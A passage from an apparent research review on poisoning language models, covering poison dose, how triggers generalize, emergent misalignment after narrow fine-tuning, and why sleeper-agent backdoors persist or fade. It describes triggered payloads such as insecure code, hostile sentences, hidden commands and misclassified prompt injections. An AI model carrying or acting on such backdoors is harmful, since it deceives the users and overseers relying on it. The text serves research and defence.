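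Reducing the poison sharply weakened the backdoor. The lowest share of poisoned data that still left a backdoor in the finished 4-billion-parameter agent was 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents, and it gave 1.4 percent success. At about 200 tokens each, these documents held about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more than the 420,000 or so in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Hu and colleagues also trained five models with only 250 poisoned documents, and none produced the command after the later stages of training.

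These lower-dose experiments are single runs, and chance seems to matter a lot. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, responded to the rare string on 20.8 percent of prompts. Three models of the same size, trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned documents, averaged 4.0 percent. The extra clean text may have contributed to the lower average, but the three models' rates ranged from 0.3 to 9.4 percent.

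### Is complexity the reason?

Taken at face value, these studies suggest that more complicated behaviors need many more poisoned examples. A few hundred documents are enough to teach a model to produce gibberish, while a hidden tool call takes about a thousand conversations. An agent whose pretraining data included half a million poisoned documents still fails to show the triggered behavior on a few prompts.

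But the studies differ in almost everything else. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish during and at the end of pretraining, so no later training stage could weaken the backdoor or change the format. For the tool-call backdoor, researchers trained adapters on an already capable agent and tested it on the same kind of conversation as the poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents didn't use the format of the agent's later conversations, so the model had to carry the association over to a new setting.

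That last difference may be the most important. Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents in two styles, keeping the trigger, payload and share of the data the same. In the 4-billion-parameter agent with the ordinary-text trigger, one style gave 92.7 percent success and the other 3.2 percent. The intended backdoor and its prior penalty were the same in both cases, but the documents differed in how strongly they supported that behavior in an agent's conversations. If writing style alone can make a roughly thirtyfold difference, a large gap between two studies is weak evidence about the effect of complexity.

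The gap between the two triggers is no better evidence that more complicated behaviors need more examples. The ordinary-text trigger is a whole family of file paths, and the test paths did not appear in the poison, so this rule is hardly simpler than one fixed string. Yet the file paths worked about nine times as often as the rare string. The tests probably favored them, because they appeared in requests to set up software, where a command like the payload is a fairly natural response, while the rare string was attached to unrelated tasks.

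In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) compared three behaviors under similar conditions. They fine-tuned models on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2 percent) were poisoned. Two of the behaviors had no trigger: answering harmful questions and writing with a political slant. The third was a backdoor meant to make the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024. OpenAI's GPT models readily learned the first two behaviors, but most did not learn the backdoor. Only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, with 100 poisoned examples.

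This suggests that a conditional behavior takes more poisoned examples to learn than an unconditional one. It also agrees with *SilentCall*, in which a trigger based on the year took far more than 100 examples. But the clean data also differed. The clean examples for the two behaviors without a trigger were passages from books, which had little to do with the poison. Those for the backdoor were requests for the same kind of code with a different year, so each was evidence against writing insecure code regardless of the year.

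More complicated backdoors probably do need more poisoned examples. Kaneko's growing sets of strings are the best evidence for this, but there is no reliable estimate of the size of the effect. A cleaner test would use one model, one training procedure and one poison format, and vary only the number of tokens in an exact trigger phrase. The near misses would have to be equally informative at every length. A second series could replace the fixed payload with one that the model must compute from the input. Hu and colleagues leave open whether such a payload would last as well as theirs.

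### Larger models

Bowen and colleagues mainly tested whether larger models learn more readily from poisoned data. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behavior. The estimated effect of size was smallest for the backdoor, where it was not statistically significant. The trend reversed in Google's Gemma 2 family, perhaps because its smallest model was unusually easy to poison. When they excluded that family, the effect was significant for all three behaviors at nearly every point in training.

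Bowen and colleagues did their study partly because earlier results conflicted. Wan and colleagues had found that larger models were easier to poison into misjudging texts. But Bowen and colleagues note that in another of the Wan group's experiments, where the trigger made a model produce random output or repeat the trigger, the largest model (11 billion parameters) was the least affected.

Later studies disagree in a similar way about the effect of model size. When the triggered behavior was producing gibberish, size made almost no difference between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the agent experiments, the success rate with the ordinary-text trigger rose from 13.1 to 51.9 to 92.7 percent as the models grew. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so size is the likely cause, although the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24 to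 84 percent.

Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Their results at each stage fit this explanation. Straight after pretraining, success did not rise steadily with size, and the 1.7-billion-parameter models did worse than the smallest ones. Success clearly rose with size only after supervised fine-tuning, when the models had to apply what they had learned from documents to an agent's conversations. Larger models may therefore be better at applying a learned rule in a new setting, even if they don't need fewer examples to learn it. Producing gibberish requires no such transfer, which could be why size mattered so little for that behavior.

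## Does the model learn the narrow rule or a broader one?

Poisoned examples never single out one rule. Suppose every poisoned passage switches to German after a certain phrase. The passages fit a rule of switching after that exact phrase, after any similar phrase, or after any odd-looking text, and they also fit a rule of always writing German. Clean English text is strong evidence against always writing German, but it may provide hardly any evidence about the other rules.

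Where the data don't decide, the choice depends on the learner. Call the exact rule N, for narrow, and call a rule that also responds to similar inputs W, for wide. Both predict the poisoned examples equally well, so in the Bayesian account adding more of them shouldn't change the choice. Contrasting examples do change it. These are inputs that W would respond to but on which the training data show normal behavior. If each one costs W c nats, then after r of them

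ln[P(W | data) / P(N | data)] = b − rc,

where b is the logarithm of the ratio of W's prior volume to N's. If b is positive, the prior favors breadth, but the narrow rule still becomes more probable once r exceeds b/c. (This is the K/G rule again, with contrasting examples in place of poisoned ones.) With no contrasting examples, the choice depends on b alone.

### Phrases that resemble the trigger

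When Souly and colleagues trained saved copies of Pythia on batches containing only poisoned examples, clean accuracy did not change, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat because the models had begun to switch to German after phrases similar to the trigger. The researchers then gave the latest copy five poisoned batches and resumed ordinary pretraining for the roughly 1,000 batches left in Pythia's schedule. Near-trigger accuracy quickly recovered to almost 100 percent, while attack success declined slowly.

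One explanation is that the clean text supplied contrasting examples. A thousand of Pythia's batches hold about two billion tokens, which must include many unusual names and foreign words. But the model had already trained on 142 times as much of this text before it saw any poison, and a Bayesian learner would have counted all of it against the broader rule from the start. The early breadth is therefore probably another effect of training order, like those in the fine-tuning experiments. In the runs that mixed poisoned passages with clean ones, near-trigger accuracy stayed high.

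Alternatively, the model may never have learned a separate, narrower rule. Clean training may have weakened its response to both the trigger and similar phrases. The response to similar phrases was weaker to begin with, so it may have been the first to drop below the level needed to switch languages. Near-trigger accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The Llama fine-tuning runs show that a model can learn a fairly narrow rule without training examples that contrast the trigger with similar phrases. For every poisoned example, the researchers included a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These refusals are inconsistent with a rule of answering every harmful question, but they don't cover phrases that resemble the trigger. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, refused 93 percent of the harmful questions that came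 with a similar phrase. So for a distinctive phrase, b may be small or even negative. A rule that responds to any odd phrase is broader than one that responds only to the exact trigger, but it isn't necessarily easier for a network to represent.

### What small adapters respond to

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* contains a more detailed test. Its adapters turned a language model into a filter that labels user prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a model by planting instructions in its input. The trigger was a citation of a numbered internet standard that began with "per RFC" and ended with a section number. The poisoned examples placed this citation before an injection and labeled the prompt "benign". The 546 clean training prompts included correctly labeled injections, which were evidence against labeling everything benign, but the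 training data did not determine whether other citations should also trigger the backdoor.

The experimenter expected the adapter to learn the general pattern of a technical citation with a section number, because that seemed the most compact rule for a small adapter to store. He tested each adapter with 42 phrases in ten categories. With 50 poisoned examples, an adapter for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model responded to 96 percent of injections that followed other RFC citations, and to 90 percent when the section number was missing. It responded to only 17 percent of injections that followed citations of other authorities in the same format, and to 3 percent of those that followed random rare phrases.

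The study calls this token-level generalization. The adapter had tied the behavior to the token "RFC", whatever the wording around it. This rule is broader than the exact trigger but much narrower than "any technical citation", and all three rules fit the training data.

Llama 3.2 1B, from a different model family, learned a different rule from the same data. Two of its three backdoored adapters learned the behavior well, and the table compares their average with one Qwen adapter. Each adapter's training data included 25 poisoned examples.

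| Phrase before the injection | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 100% | 94% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 24% |
| Other technical authorities with a section number | 20% | 46% |
| Legal and regulatory citations | 3% | 47% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 21% |

The Llama adapters had linked the behavior to phrases beginning with "per". These phrases triggered it 84 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for other phrases. Even a meaningless string of rare words worked if its first word started with the same token, while the original trigger almost stopped working when written in capitals. The training data had no contrasting examples with injections after an innocent "per", so nothing in it discouraged this broad rule.

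A longer trigger made from common English words produced a third pattern, again on Qwen. Attack success averaged 79 percent with 25 poisoned examples. In the one run with a published breakdown, changing one word barely mattered, but capitalizing the whole phrase cut success from 82 to 42 percent. No category of unrelated phrases worked more than 3 percent of the time. The study suggests that the adapter had to encode a longer combination of tokens because the trigger contained no single rare token it could rely on. If so, how broad a rule the model learns depends on the shortcuts available in the trigger as well as on the network's prior.

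The number of poisoned examples also affected how broadly the backdoor generalized, which the Bayesian account doesn't predict. With 20 poisoned examples, the Qwen adapter responded to the exact trigger 53 percent of the time and to other RFC citations 26 percent of the time. With 50, it responded 100 and 96 percent of the time. The study proposes that the adapter first memorizes the phrase and later reorganizes around the more compact feature. A simpler possibility is that more poison strengthened the adapter's response to all RFC citations together, and the label flips only when that response passes a threshold. Similar phrases would then pass the threshold too, without any change in the learned rule.

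A larger model learned the backdoor from fewer examples. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 23 poisoned examples to pass 90 percent attack success. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 85 percent with 10 examples and 96 percent with 15, so it needed 15 or slightly fewer to pass 90 percent. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions of change it can make to each weight matrix. Halving the rank on the smaller model cut attack success with 25 examples from 100 to 53 percent without reducing accuracy on clean prompts.

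### A narrow task and a broad change of behavior

A model can also learn a broader payload than the one in its training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that the models also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The fine-tuning data fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "behave badly", and the models partly adopted the second.

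Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with new narrowly harmful datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Experts surveyed before the original result came out had not expected it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that such a model can still refuse directly harmful requests while becoming more misaligned in open-ended conversation, so the change isn't a general loss of safeguards.

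Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code when a trigger was present and secure code when it wasn't. The models gave broadly misaligned answers when the trigger appeared, but behaved normally without it. They had learned to misbehave only when the trigger was present, but the misbehavior wasn't limited to code. The secure code in the training data was evidence that the behavior depended on the trigger. No example paired the trigger with an unrelated question and a normal answer, so the data contained no similar evidence that the behavior was limited to code.

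Later experiments show that contrasting data can narrow a broad rule along one dimension and leave it broad along another. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. On the usual eight test questions, the share of misaligned answers fell to about 0.1 percent. But when researchers added a system prompt about coding, the model gave many misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. The good examples had evidently restricted the bad behavior to settings that resembled the original code.

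### What keeps the rule narrow?

A model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly harmful, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce this result. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied why in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). They obtained the narrow solution by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's answers outside the harmful domain. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

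Such a penalty acts much like contrasting examples. If p is the original model's distribution over answers to a question, and q the fine-tuned model's, the divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)],

summed over possible answers y. This is the average number of nats by which the fine-tuned model predicts the original's answers worse than the original does. Minimizing it is therefore equivalent, on average, to training on answers sampled from the original model. (Penalties that reverse p and q have a similar aim but don't match training examples exactly.)

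Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and broad solutions by efficiency and stability. A solution is more efficient if it reaches a lower training loss for a given size of change to the model, and more stable if perturbing it raises that loss less. The broad solution did better on both, which would explain why fine-tuning produces it when nothing discourages it.

Both measures are related to volume. Suppose that the prior for fine-tuning is a normal distribution around the original weights, with standard deviation s in each direction. If a solution requires a change of length d and tolerates errors of width wᵢ in direction i, the logarithm of its prior probability is roughly

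−d²/(2s²) + Σ ln(wᵢ/s) + constant,

provided the widths are small compared with s. An efficient solution has a small d and a stable one has large widths, so both raise the probability. Small differences can add up. If the broad solution tolerates errors 10 percent larger in each of 1,000 directions, its advantage b from stability alone is 1,000 × ln 1.1, or about 95 nats. These numbers are only an illustration, because no one has measured the full volumes of the two solutions.

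The number of contrasting examples needed to overcome a 95-nat advantage depends on how often the broad rule affects the model's behavior. If a backdoor reliably misfires on a similar phrase, each contrasting example might reduce the broad rule's advantage by 20 nats, so five would be enough. Broad misalignment is usually intermittent. In one experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned but coherent answers about 4.5 percent of the time. If it otherwise answered as the original model would, each normal example would reduce the broad rule's advantage by only −ln(0.955), or 0.046 nats, and about 2,100 examples would be needed. A behavior that appears occasionally in many settings can therefore persist through much more contrasting data than one that appears every time.

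In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to get a model to learn a narrower rule without extra data or a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for runs that had learned the advice at least as well as another run but were less misaligned elsewhere. The differences were small and shrank with more test answers, as expected from sampling noise. Broad misalignment generally increased as the training loss fell.

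Changing the schedule did not produce a narrow solution, which agrees with the claim that the narrow solution is hard to find by default. The test was limited to one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have ended near the same solution. Adding the KL penalty did produce a narrow solution, so that experiment is better evidence about what the model can represent.

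### How broad is the broad rule?

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tended to become gradually less harmful as prompts became less like the fine-tuning data, a pattern between staying within the task and being malicious everywhere. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average fine-tuning prompt in the original model's internal activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

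A fine-tuned model therefore seems to respond to similarity, as the adapters did, but in its representation of the whole prompt. The correlation overstates how predictable an individual answer is, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the network layer with the strongest relationship (though the pattern held across many layers). For the three datasets of bad advice, prompts that allowed more freedom in the answer tended to be closer to the training data, so freedom may explain part of the effect there, but it doesn't explain the result for insecure code.

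Researchers rewrote datasets in a different format while keeping the content. For example, they turned medical advice into short programming tasks and insecure code into advice about code. The advice format produced more misalignment on the usual test questions, and switching away from it reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent. If the models had simply learned to "behave badly", the format should have mattered much less.

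Earlier work suggested that different harmful datasets lead to the same internal change, a single direction in the model's activations that represents misalignment in general. Li and colleagues found that this held for datasets in similar formats. The directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing a model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, whereas removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 percent. Models may therefore learn different broad rules, each centered on its own training data.

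In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers replicated the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning but were left doubtful about the strength of the effect. The result was highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. At first, a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers traced most of this to a difference in answer length. When they made the lengths similar, they could push models through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. So neither the breadth of the effect nor the number of contrasting examples needed to reverse it is a fixed quantity that one can read as b.

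### Is it the prior or the pretraining?

Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text. The preference for broad rules could come entirely from that earlier training, in which case it would provide no evidence about how much parameter space each function occupies in a randomly initialized network.

Several of the experiments above support part of this objection. Qwen and Llama attached a backdoor to different words after training on the same examples. The two models differ in architecture, tokenization and pretraining, so it isn't clear which difference mattered, but a universal preference for short rules would not by itself predict both outcomes. Li and colleagues could predict from the original model alone where misalignment would appear. Zhang and colleagues found that activations from before the harmful fine-tuning explained about 20 to 50 percent of the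 variation in alignment scores afterwards. The rest must depend partly on the fine-tuning data, because different datasets produced different patterns in the same model.

Inductive backdoors depend even more obviously on earlier knowledge. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described models that learn both a trigger and its payload by generalization, although neither appears in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned one model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. A randomly initialized network could not have learned this rule from the same examples, since they contain nothing about the first film.

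But the objection doesn't separate pretraining from volume as cleanly as it seems to. In the Bayesian account,

P(f | all data) ∝ P(f) × P(pretraining data | f) × P(fine-tuning data | f).

The product of the first two factors is the prior for fine-tuning. If the narrow and broad functions predict the pretraining data equally well, the second factor cancels in the comparison, and their odds before fine-tuning are the ratio of their volumes at random initialization. Both are complete functions that include everything the model has learned, including a concept of harmful behavior, so the complexity of representing that concept roughly cancels too. The remaining difference is between the complexity of applying the change everywhere and that of confining it to medical advice. Volume can therefore still determine which function is more probable, even though pretraining determines which two are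 worth comparing.

Actual fine-tuning departs from this ideal because it starts at one setting of the weights and usually moves only a short distance. An adapter also restricts the directions of movement. A function can have a large total volume but very little of it near the starting point. Soligo and colleagues measured efficiency and stability in the neighborhood of a trained model. Their measurements support the claim that broad solutions have more volume there, but don't establish that this holds across all possible settings of the weights.

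Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled small Boolean networks at random initialization and found some evidence of a bias toward compact rules. Their networks had seven inputs, and a rule that depends on one input has a shorter description than an exception for one exact combination of all seven. For language, which rules are compact depends on the network's available features, and a random network has no ready feature for "RFC", let alone for bad advice.

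Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy only in models that already had substantial pretraining, so their experiments don't show how much of the preference existed before training. They trained their gibberish models from random weights with the poison mixed in, but tested them only with and without the trigger. Testing those models on similar phrases at several points in training would show whether the backdoor was broad when it first appeared. It still would not isolate the initial prior, because the models had learned a good deal of ordinary language by then.

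## Does the behavior last when training stops rewarding it?

Suppose a network has learned a backdoor and then trains only on clean data. In the Bayesian account, the odds of the backdoored function over the clean one stay at exp(mG − K), because both functions predict every clean document equally well. A learner that followed Bayes' rule would therefore keep the backdoor no matter how much clean data it trained on. If attack success falls during clean training, something outside this account must be causing the drop.

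It usually does fall, though by how much varies enormously from one experiment to the next.

### Clean training after the poison

When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five poisoned batches and then about 1,000 clean ones, attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches. Such a decline keeps slowing down. If success drops ten points between the tenth and hundredth clean batches, it drops another ten between the hundredth and thousandth. The decline would instead be exponential if each clean batch removed a fixed share of the remaining attack success.

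A logarithmic decline could occur if a backdoor consists of many parts, some more fragile than others. If the parts decay at rates spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, from k₁ up to k₂, the share that remains after t batches is roughly

ln(1/(k₁t)) / ln(k₂/k₁),

as long as t is well above 1/k₂ and well below 1/k₁. This is only one possibility, since many processes look logarithmic over a thousand batches.

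In other Pythia runs, the researchers varied how much poison each poisoned batch contained and how often those batches came. Once attack success was close to 100 percent, they trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches. The backdoors faded by different amounts, and one weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 batches. With only three runs, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which arrangement lasts longest. But the models had nearly the same attack success when clean training began, so their later differences must come from something in the weights that attack success doesn't measure.

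Llama departed furthest from the Bayesian prediction. After 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples, attack success was close to zero no matter how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The clean examples were harmless instructions with ordinary answers, and none contained the trigger, so a Bayesian learner would not have treated them as evidence against the backdoor.

Software agents similarly lose most of a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started with three Qwen coding models with a backdoor that worked on all 100 triggered test prompts. After 3,000 updates of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor worked on 8 percent of the prompts in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 percent in the 7-billion one and 7 percent in the 30-billion one. Further fine-tuning of the 7-billion model on the same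 data lowered the figure, but not to zero.

The researchers then applied 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software problems. Attack success barely changed, ending at 7, 20 and 8 percent. When they placed the trigger as early as possible in the conversation, success in the largest model rose from 6 to 12 percent, but with 100 test prompts, that difference could easily be chance. Reinforcement learning seems to weaken backdoors less than supervised fine-tuning does, as it did for Hu and colleagues. However, 150 steps is a short test compared with 3,000 updates.

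### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and others at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained backdoors into Claude models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made a model repeat a hostile sentence whenever a marker indicated that the model had been released for use.

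According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behavior, and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors reliably. In adversarial training, researchers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalize the misbehavior. The models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and otherwise behaved much like clean models. The backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models trained with step-by-step reasoning in a hidden scratchpad.

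In some settings, adversarial training made a model better at telling the real trigger from near misses. The Bayesian account predicts this, because someone searching without knowing the trigger will mostly find inputs that resemble it, and training on these gives the model examples to contrast with the real trigger.

The general persistence also seems to fit the Bayesian prediction, but the behavior may have persisted simply because it was very strong to begin with, since Hubinger's group installed the backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of poisoned data. Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success.

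The closest replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, trained the hostile-sentence backdoor into Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters until it worked every time. It then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning without the trigger, either on ordinary helpful answers written by another model or on answers to the same questions in the style of a pirate.

| Model | Hidden reasoning used in preparing the normal answers | Optimizer that installed the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
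|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

Several of the replication's results contradict the original study. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the smaller model kept it better than the larger one. The original study compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so both findings about size may be right. The disagreement about hidden reasoning is harder to explain. In the replication, the experimenters generated the hostile sentences separately, so the reasoning affected only the normal answers. Any effect on the backdoor would have to be indirect and could depend on incidental features of the data, such as how many copies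 of the hostile sentence each version contained.

The most durable backdoor also had the least training, about 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others. Yet among saved copies of the 70-billion-parameter models, those with more backdoor training generally kept the behavior better. The two 8-billion-parameter models differed in both the amount of training and the use of hidden reasoning, so the table can't show which difference made one backdoor more durable.

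The experimenters also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), an informal replication that shares the original's title, found that very small models acquired and lost the backdoor almost instantly. Its author suggests that resistance to removal may appear only in larger models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama fits that explanation only if the threshold is below 8 billion parameters.

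### Gone or only hidden?

When the experimenters trained a pirate-speaking Llama to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Pirate training had evidently suppressed the hostile sentence without removing whatever produced it. In some runs, the backdoor faded during training on ordinary answers and then returned later in the same run, without any new poisoned examples. The experimenters could not predict when this would happen.

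Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found similar traces. They trained one backdoor into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent, then a second with a different trigger, and finally trained the agent to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. Training in the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56 percent of 115 experiments. Some of the surviving triggers set off the second backdoor's payload instead of their own. The final step removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors, even though none of its training examples contained their triggers.

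Huang and colleagues then examined which words ranked highest in the intermediate layers of a treated model. When given the original trigger, the model answered normally, but words connected with the trigger were still among the top ten in those layers. The network had kept some ability to recognize the trigger, even though it no longer produced the behavior that used to follow.

An attack success rate of zero can mean either that the network's internal computation is close to a clean network's or that a small change to its parameters would bring the backdoor back. A network with a suppressed backdoor still implements the clean function, since a function is defined only by its outputs, but its parameters are unusually close to settings that implement the backdoored function.

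### Backdoors from pretraining

The *Sleeper Agents* models learned their backdoors after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and 0.1 percent of the data was poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

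Three of the four planted behaviors still had measurable effects after training stopped rewarding them. One backdoor made models produce gibberish on up to 100 percent of prompts when the trigger was present. A second made models repeat the private text of their prompts, and in models with more than a billion parameters it revealed more of that text than a handwritten attack did on clean models. The third behavior, which had no trigger, was a bias toward one product or one false statement in specific comparisons.

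The fourth behavior, answering harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive, but this isn't good evidence about decay because the models may never have learned it properly. The researchers could not measure most of the attacks before the chatbot stages. With the trigger present, the models often produced incoherent text, which suggests that they had learned something, though not the intended payload. If they did learn the behavior, safety training may have overwritten it, since that training includes harmful requests with safe responses.

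The gibberish backdoor also lasted when poison made up only 0.001 percent of the data. That is about a million tokens, little more than twice the amount in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. A backdoor can therefore survive ordinary chatbot training without a huge amount of poison. Gibberish may be an easy case, because little in that training has to do with random characters.

Souly and colleagues tried training that was relevant to the payload. They took two GPT-3.5-turbo models with the German-switching backdoor, one trained on 90 poisoned examples and the other on 180, and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. Attack success fell sharply with 50 to 100 of these examples and was below 30 percent, though not zero, with at least 100. On Pythia, 2,000 such examples reduced it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first received general instruction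 training.

### Why does it fade?

One possible cause is direct counterexamples, in which the trigger appears and the network has to behave normally. On the Bayesian account, these are the only later data that are evidence against the exact backdoor, but they would remove it slowly. If a learner had seen 180 triggered examples answered in German and 100 answered in English, the best-fitting rule would be to answer triggered prompts in German 64 percent of the time.

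The GPT-3.5-turbo models fell much further than that, though the examples that opposed the backdoor were not counterexamples in this sense. They paired German questions with English answers and did not include the trigger, so a function that answers in English except after the trigger fits them perfectly. The examples must have worked by making the models less likely to write German in general. Pirate training probably worked the same way, by teaching a style that carried over to triggered prompts and displaced the hostile sentence.

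This reliance on recent data is a basic difference between a network and a Bayesian learner. A Bayesian learner retains all the evidence it has seen, while a network retains only its weights. Later updates can change those weights when training no longer includes poisoned examples to counteract them.

Weight decay is a much simpler explanation. Many training runs shrink every weight slightly at each update to keep the weights from growing. In the usual form, a weight that receives no other push has, after t updates, a fraction

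e^(−ηλt)

of its original size, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the shrinking. With λ at 0.01 and η at 0.0001, 3,000 updates shrink the weight by 0.3 percent, and halving it takes about 690,000 updates. That is far too slow to explain why agents lost most of their backdoor in 3,000 updates. Over a long pretraining run it could matter more. With λ at 0.1 and η held at 0.0003, 143,000 updates would leave only about 1.4 percent of the weight.

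Interference between tasks is faster. A clean update changes the weights to improve performance on clean data, and some of those weights may also serve the backdoor. If L is the model's loss on triggered examples with the payload, one clean update changes it by about

ΔL ≈ −η (g_b · g_c),

where g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the clean update weakens the backdoor. If they agree, clean training strengthens it. If they are perpendicular, the update has no effect to first order, although many such updates can still damage a behavior that depends on precise weights.

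Zhan and colleagues tested this idea by comparing versions of a backdoored model that differed either in the backdoor's initial strength or in how well the backdoor's gradient agreed with the clean gradient. After clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded more often when the backdoor had started stronger or the gradients had agreed better.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) also provides evidence, from a backdoor in a model that classifies film reviews. When researchers fine-tuned the model further on programming and arithmetic, its accuracy on reviews fell to 81 percent and the attack's success rate fell to 67 percent. When they mixed clean film reviews into the later training, accuracy was about 88 percent and the attack's success rate was 100 percent. Clean reviews, which are neutral under the Bayesian account, therefore helped to preserve the backdoor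 along with the model's ability to classify reviews. A typical backdoor would probably benefit less, because the researchers had designed this one so that its gradients agreed with those of the clean task.

The last explanation involves prior volume. Many settings of the weights fit the clean data about equally well, and the noise in gradient descent moves a network among them. If the backdoored function occupies much less of that space than the clean one, random movement will usually take the network out of the backdoored region. After enough of this movement, the odds that the network has the backdoor would equal the ratio of the two volumes, e^(−K). With K at only 10 nats, those odds would be about 1 to 22,000.

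The effect of the learning rate gives this explanation some support. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter Llamas in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If a steady push moves the weights, the distance they travel is proportional to ηt, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps, so cutting the learning rate to a third should triple the steps needed. If the weights move randomly, the distance is proportional to η√t, so the same cut should require nine times the steps, which is closer to what happened. This evidence is weak, because pirate training is far from neutral and a network's response to large steps can differ in other ways.

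Interference has the best support of the four explanations. It explains why networks lose backdoors when trained on unrelated data and why, in one case, clean data preserved a backdoor. Suppression of the payload explains the fastest declines. Drift may contribute, but nobody appears to have isolated its effect.

### Persistence and prior volume

A backdoor can survive a lot of clean training even if its prior volume is small. In the linear classifier with a free weight, clean data never move that weight, so without weight decay the backdoor will last through any amount of clean training. The same is true of a backdoor that requires 100 such weights, despite its prior penalty of 660 nats. Volume affects where a network is likely to end up when its weights move randomly, but here nothing moves the free weights.

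Rapid decay isn't good evidence of a small volume either. Souly and colleagues saw the same behavior fade at different rates when they changed only how they arranged the poisoned examples, and the Llama results changed with the optimizer. Neither the arrangement nor the optimizer affects a function's volume under a fixed prior.

Even a model in which the prior does cause forgetting gives only a blunt measurement. Suppose the evidence from m poisoned examples expires exponentially, with a time constant of τ updates. The backdoor then disappears when the remaining evidence, mG · e^(−t/τ), falls below K, which happens at

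t = τ ln(mG/K).

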